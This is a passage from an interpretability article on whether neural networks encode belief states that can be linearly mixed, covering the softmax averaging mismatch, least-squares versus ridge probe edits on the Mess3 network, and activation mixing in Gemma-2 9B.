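We can predict a mismatch at the last layer. Averaging two representations after the final normalization averages their logits, but the average belief requires averaging their probabilities. In the two-state example, the midpoint between certainty of state 1 and certainty of state 2 should give A a probability of 55%, but averaging the logits gives 60%. The network can still predict correctly on real text because its representation has room for curved functions of the belief as well as the belief itself. Like the helix in the section on curved families, the representation can contain a coordinate that mixes correctly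 while the rest does not.

A good fit may also reflect the input more than anything the network has learned. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on four-state sources and found that beliefs could be decoded about as easily from untrained ones. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which searches large language models for simplexes, warns that a group of features can form one merely by covering different parts of some variable, without representing a mixture. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found relevant information in early layers that later computation bypassed.

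The most direct evidence comes from the original Mess3 network. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted two linear probes to it and used each to edit the activations toward a new belief. One was an ordinary least-squares fit, and the other was a *ridge* fit, which penalizes large weights. They compared the network's predictions after each edit with the correct predictions for the new belief:

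| Probe | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The least-squares probe read the belief about 40 times more accurately, but editing with it had virtually no effect on the output. The reason is in the formula for a probe's weight along each principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty).

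Without a penalty, a tiny covariance can give an enormous weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary. One such direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held more than 90% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. If a weight is 1,000, an edit of 0.0005 changes the probe's reading by 0.5 but is far too small to affect the network.

With the ridge probe, the edits moved the predictions mostly as the new beliefs required, from three starting points to targets all over the triangle. This is good evidence that something close to belief mixing can work in this network. The result depends on the ridge penalty, though, which Emneby and colleagues chose for giving the best edits, not the best readings. Some of the remaining error may come from the softmax mismatch. At the midpoint between two fully certain Mess3 beliefs, mixing the logits would give a squared error of about 0.003,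 similar to the error in the table.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) mixed activations in Gemma-2 9B, a much larger model that had learned to recommend flights by imitating an ideal Bayesian assistant. They averaged its activations over 500 conversations that implied a strong preference, such as for cheap flights. They then replaced the activations in a new conversation with an equal mix of the original activations and this average.

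In 77% of cases, the model's recommendation changed or stayed the same as the new belief required, compared with about 50% by chance. Random vectors of the same length barely affected the recommendation. An edit at one token position and layer did nothing, so the researchers had to mix the activations at 33 positions and eight layers. In the upper layers, they could still decode the belief, but mixing there no longer worked.

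The score depends only on which flight the model recommends, so a sudden switch from one flight to another would count as a success, even though exact mixing would change the probabilities gradually.
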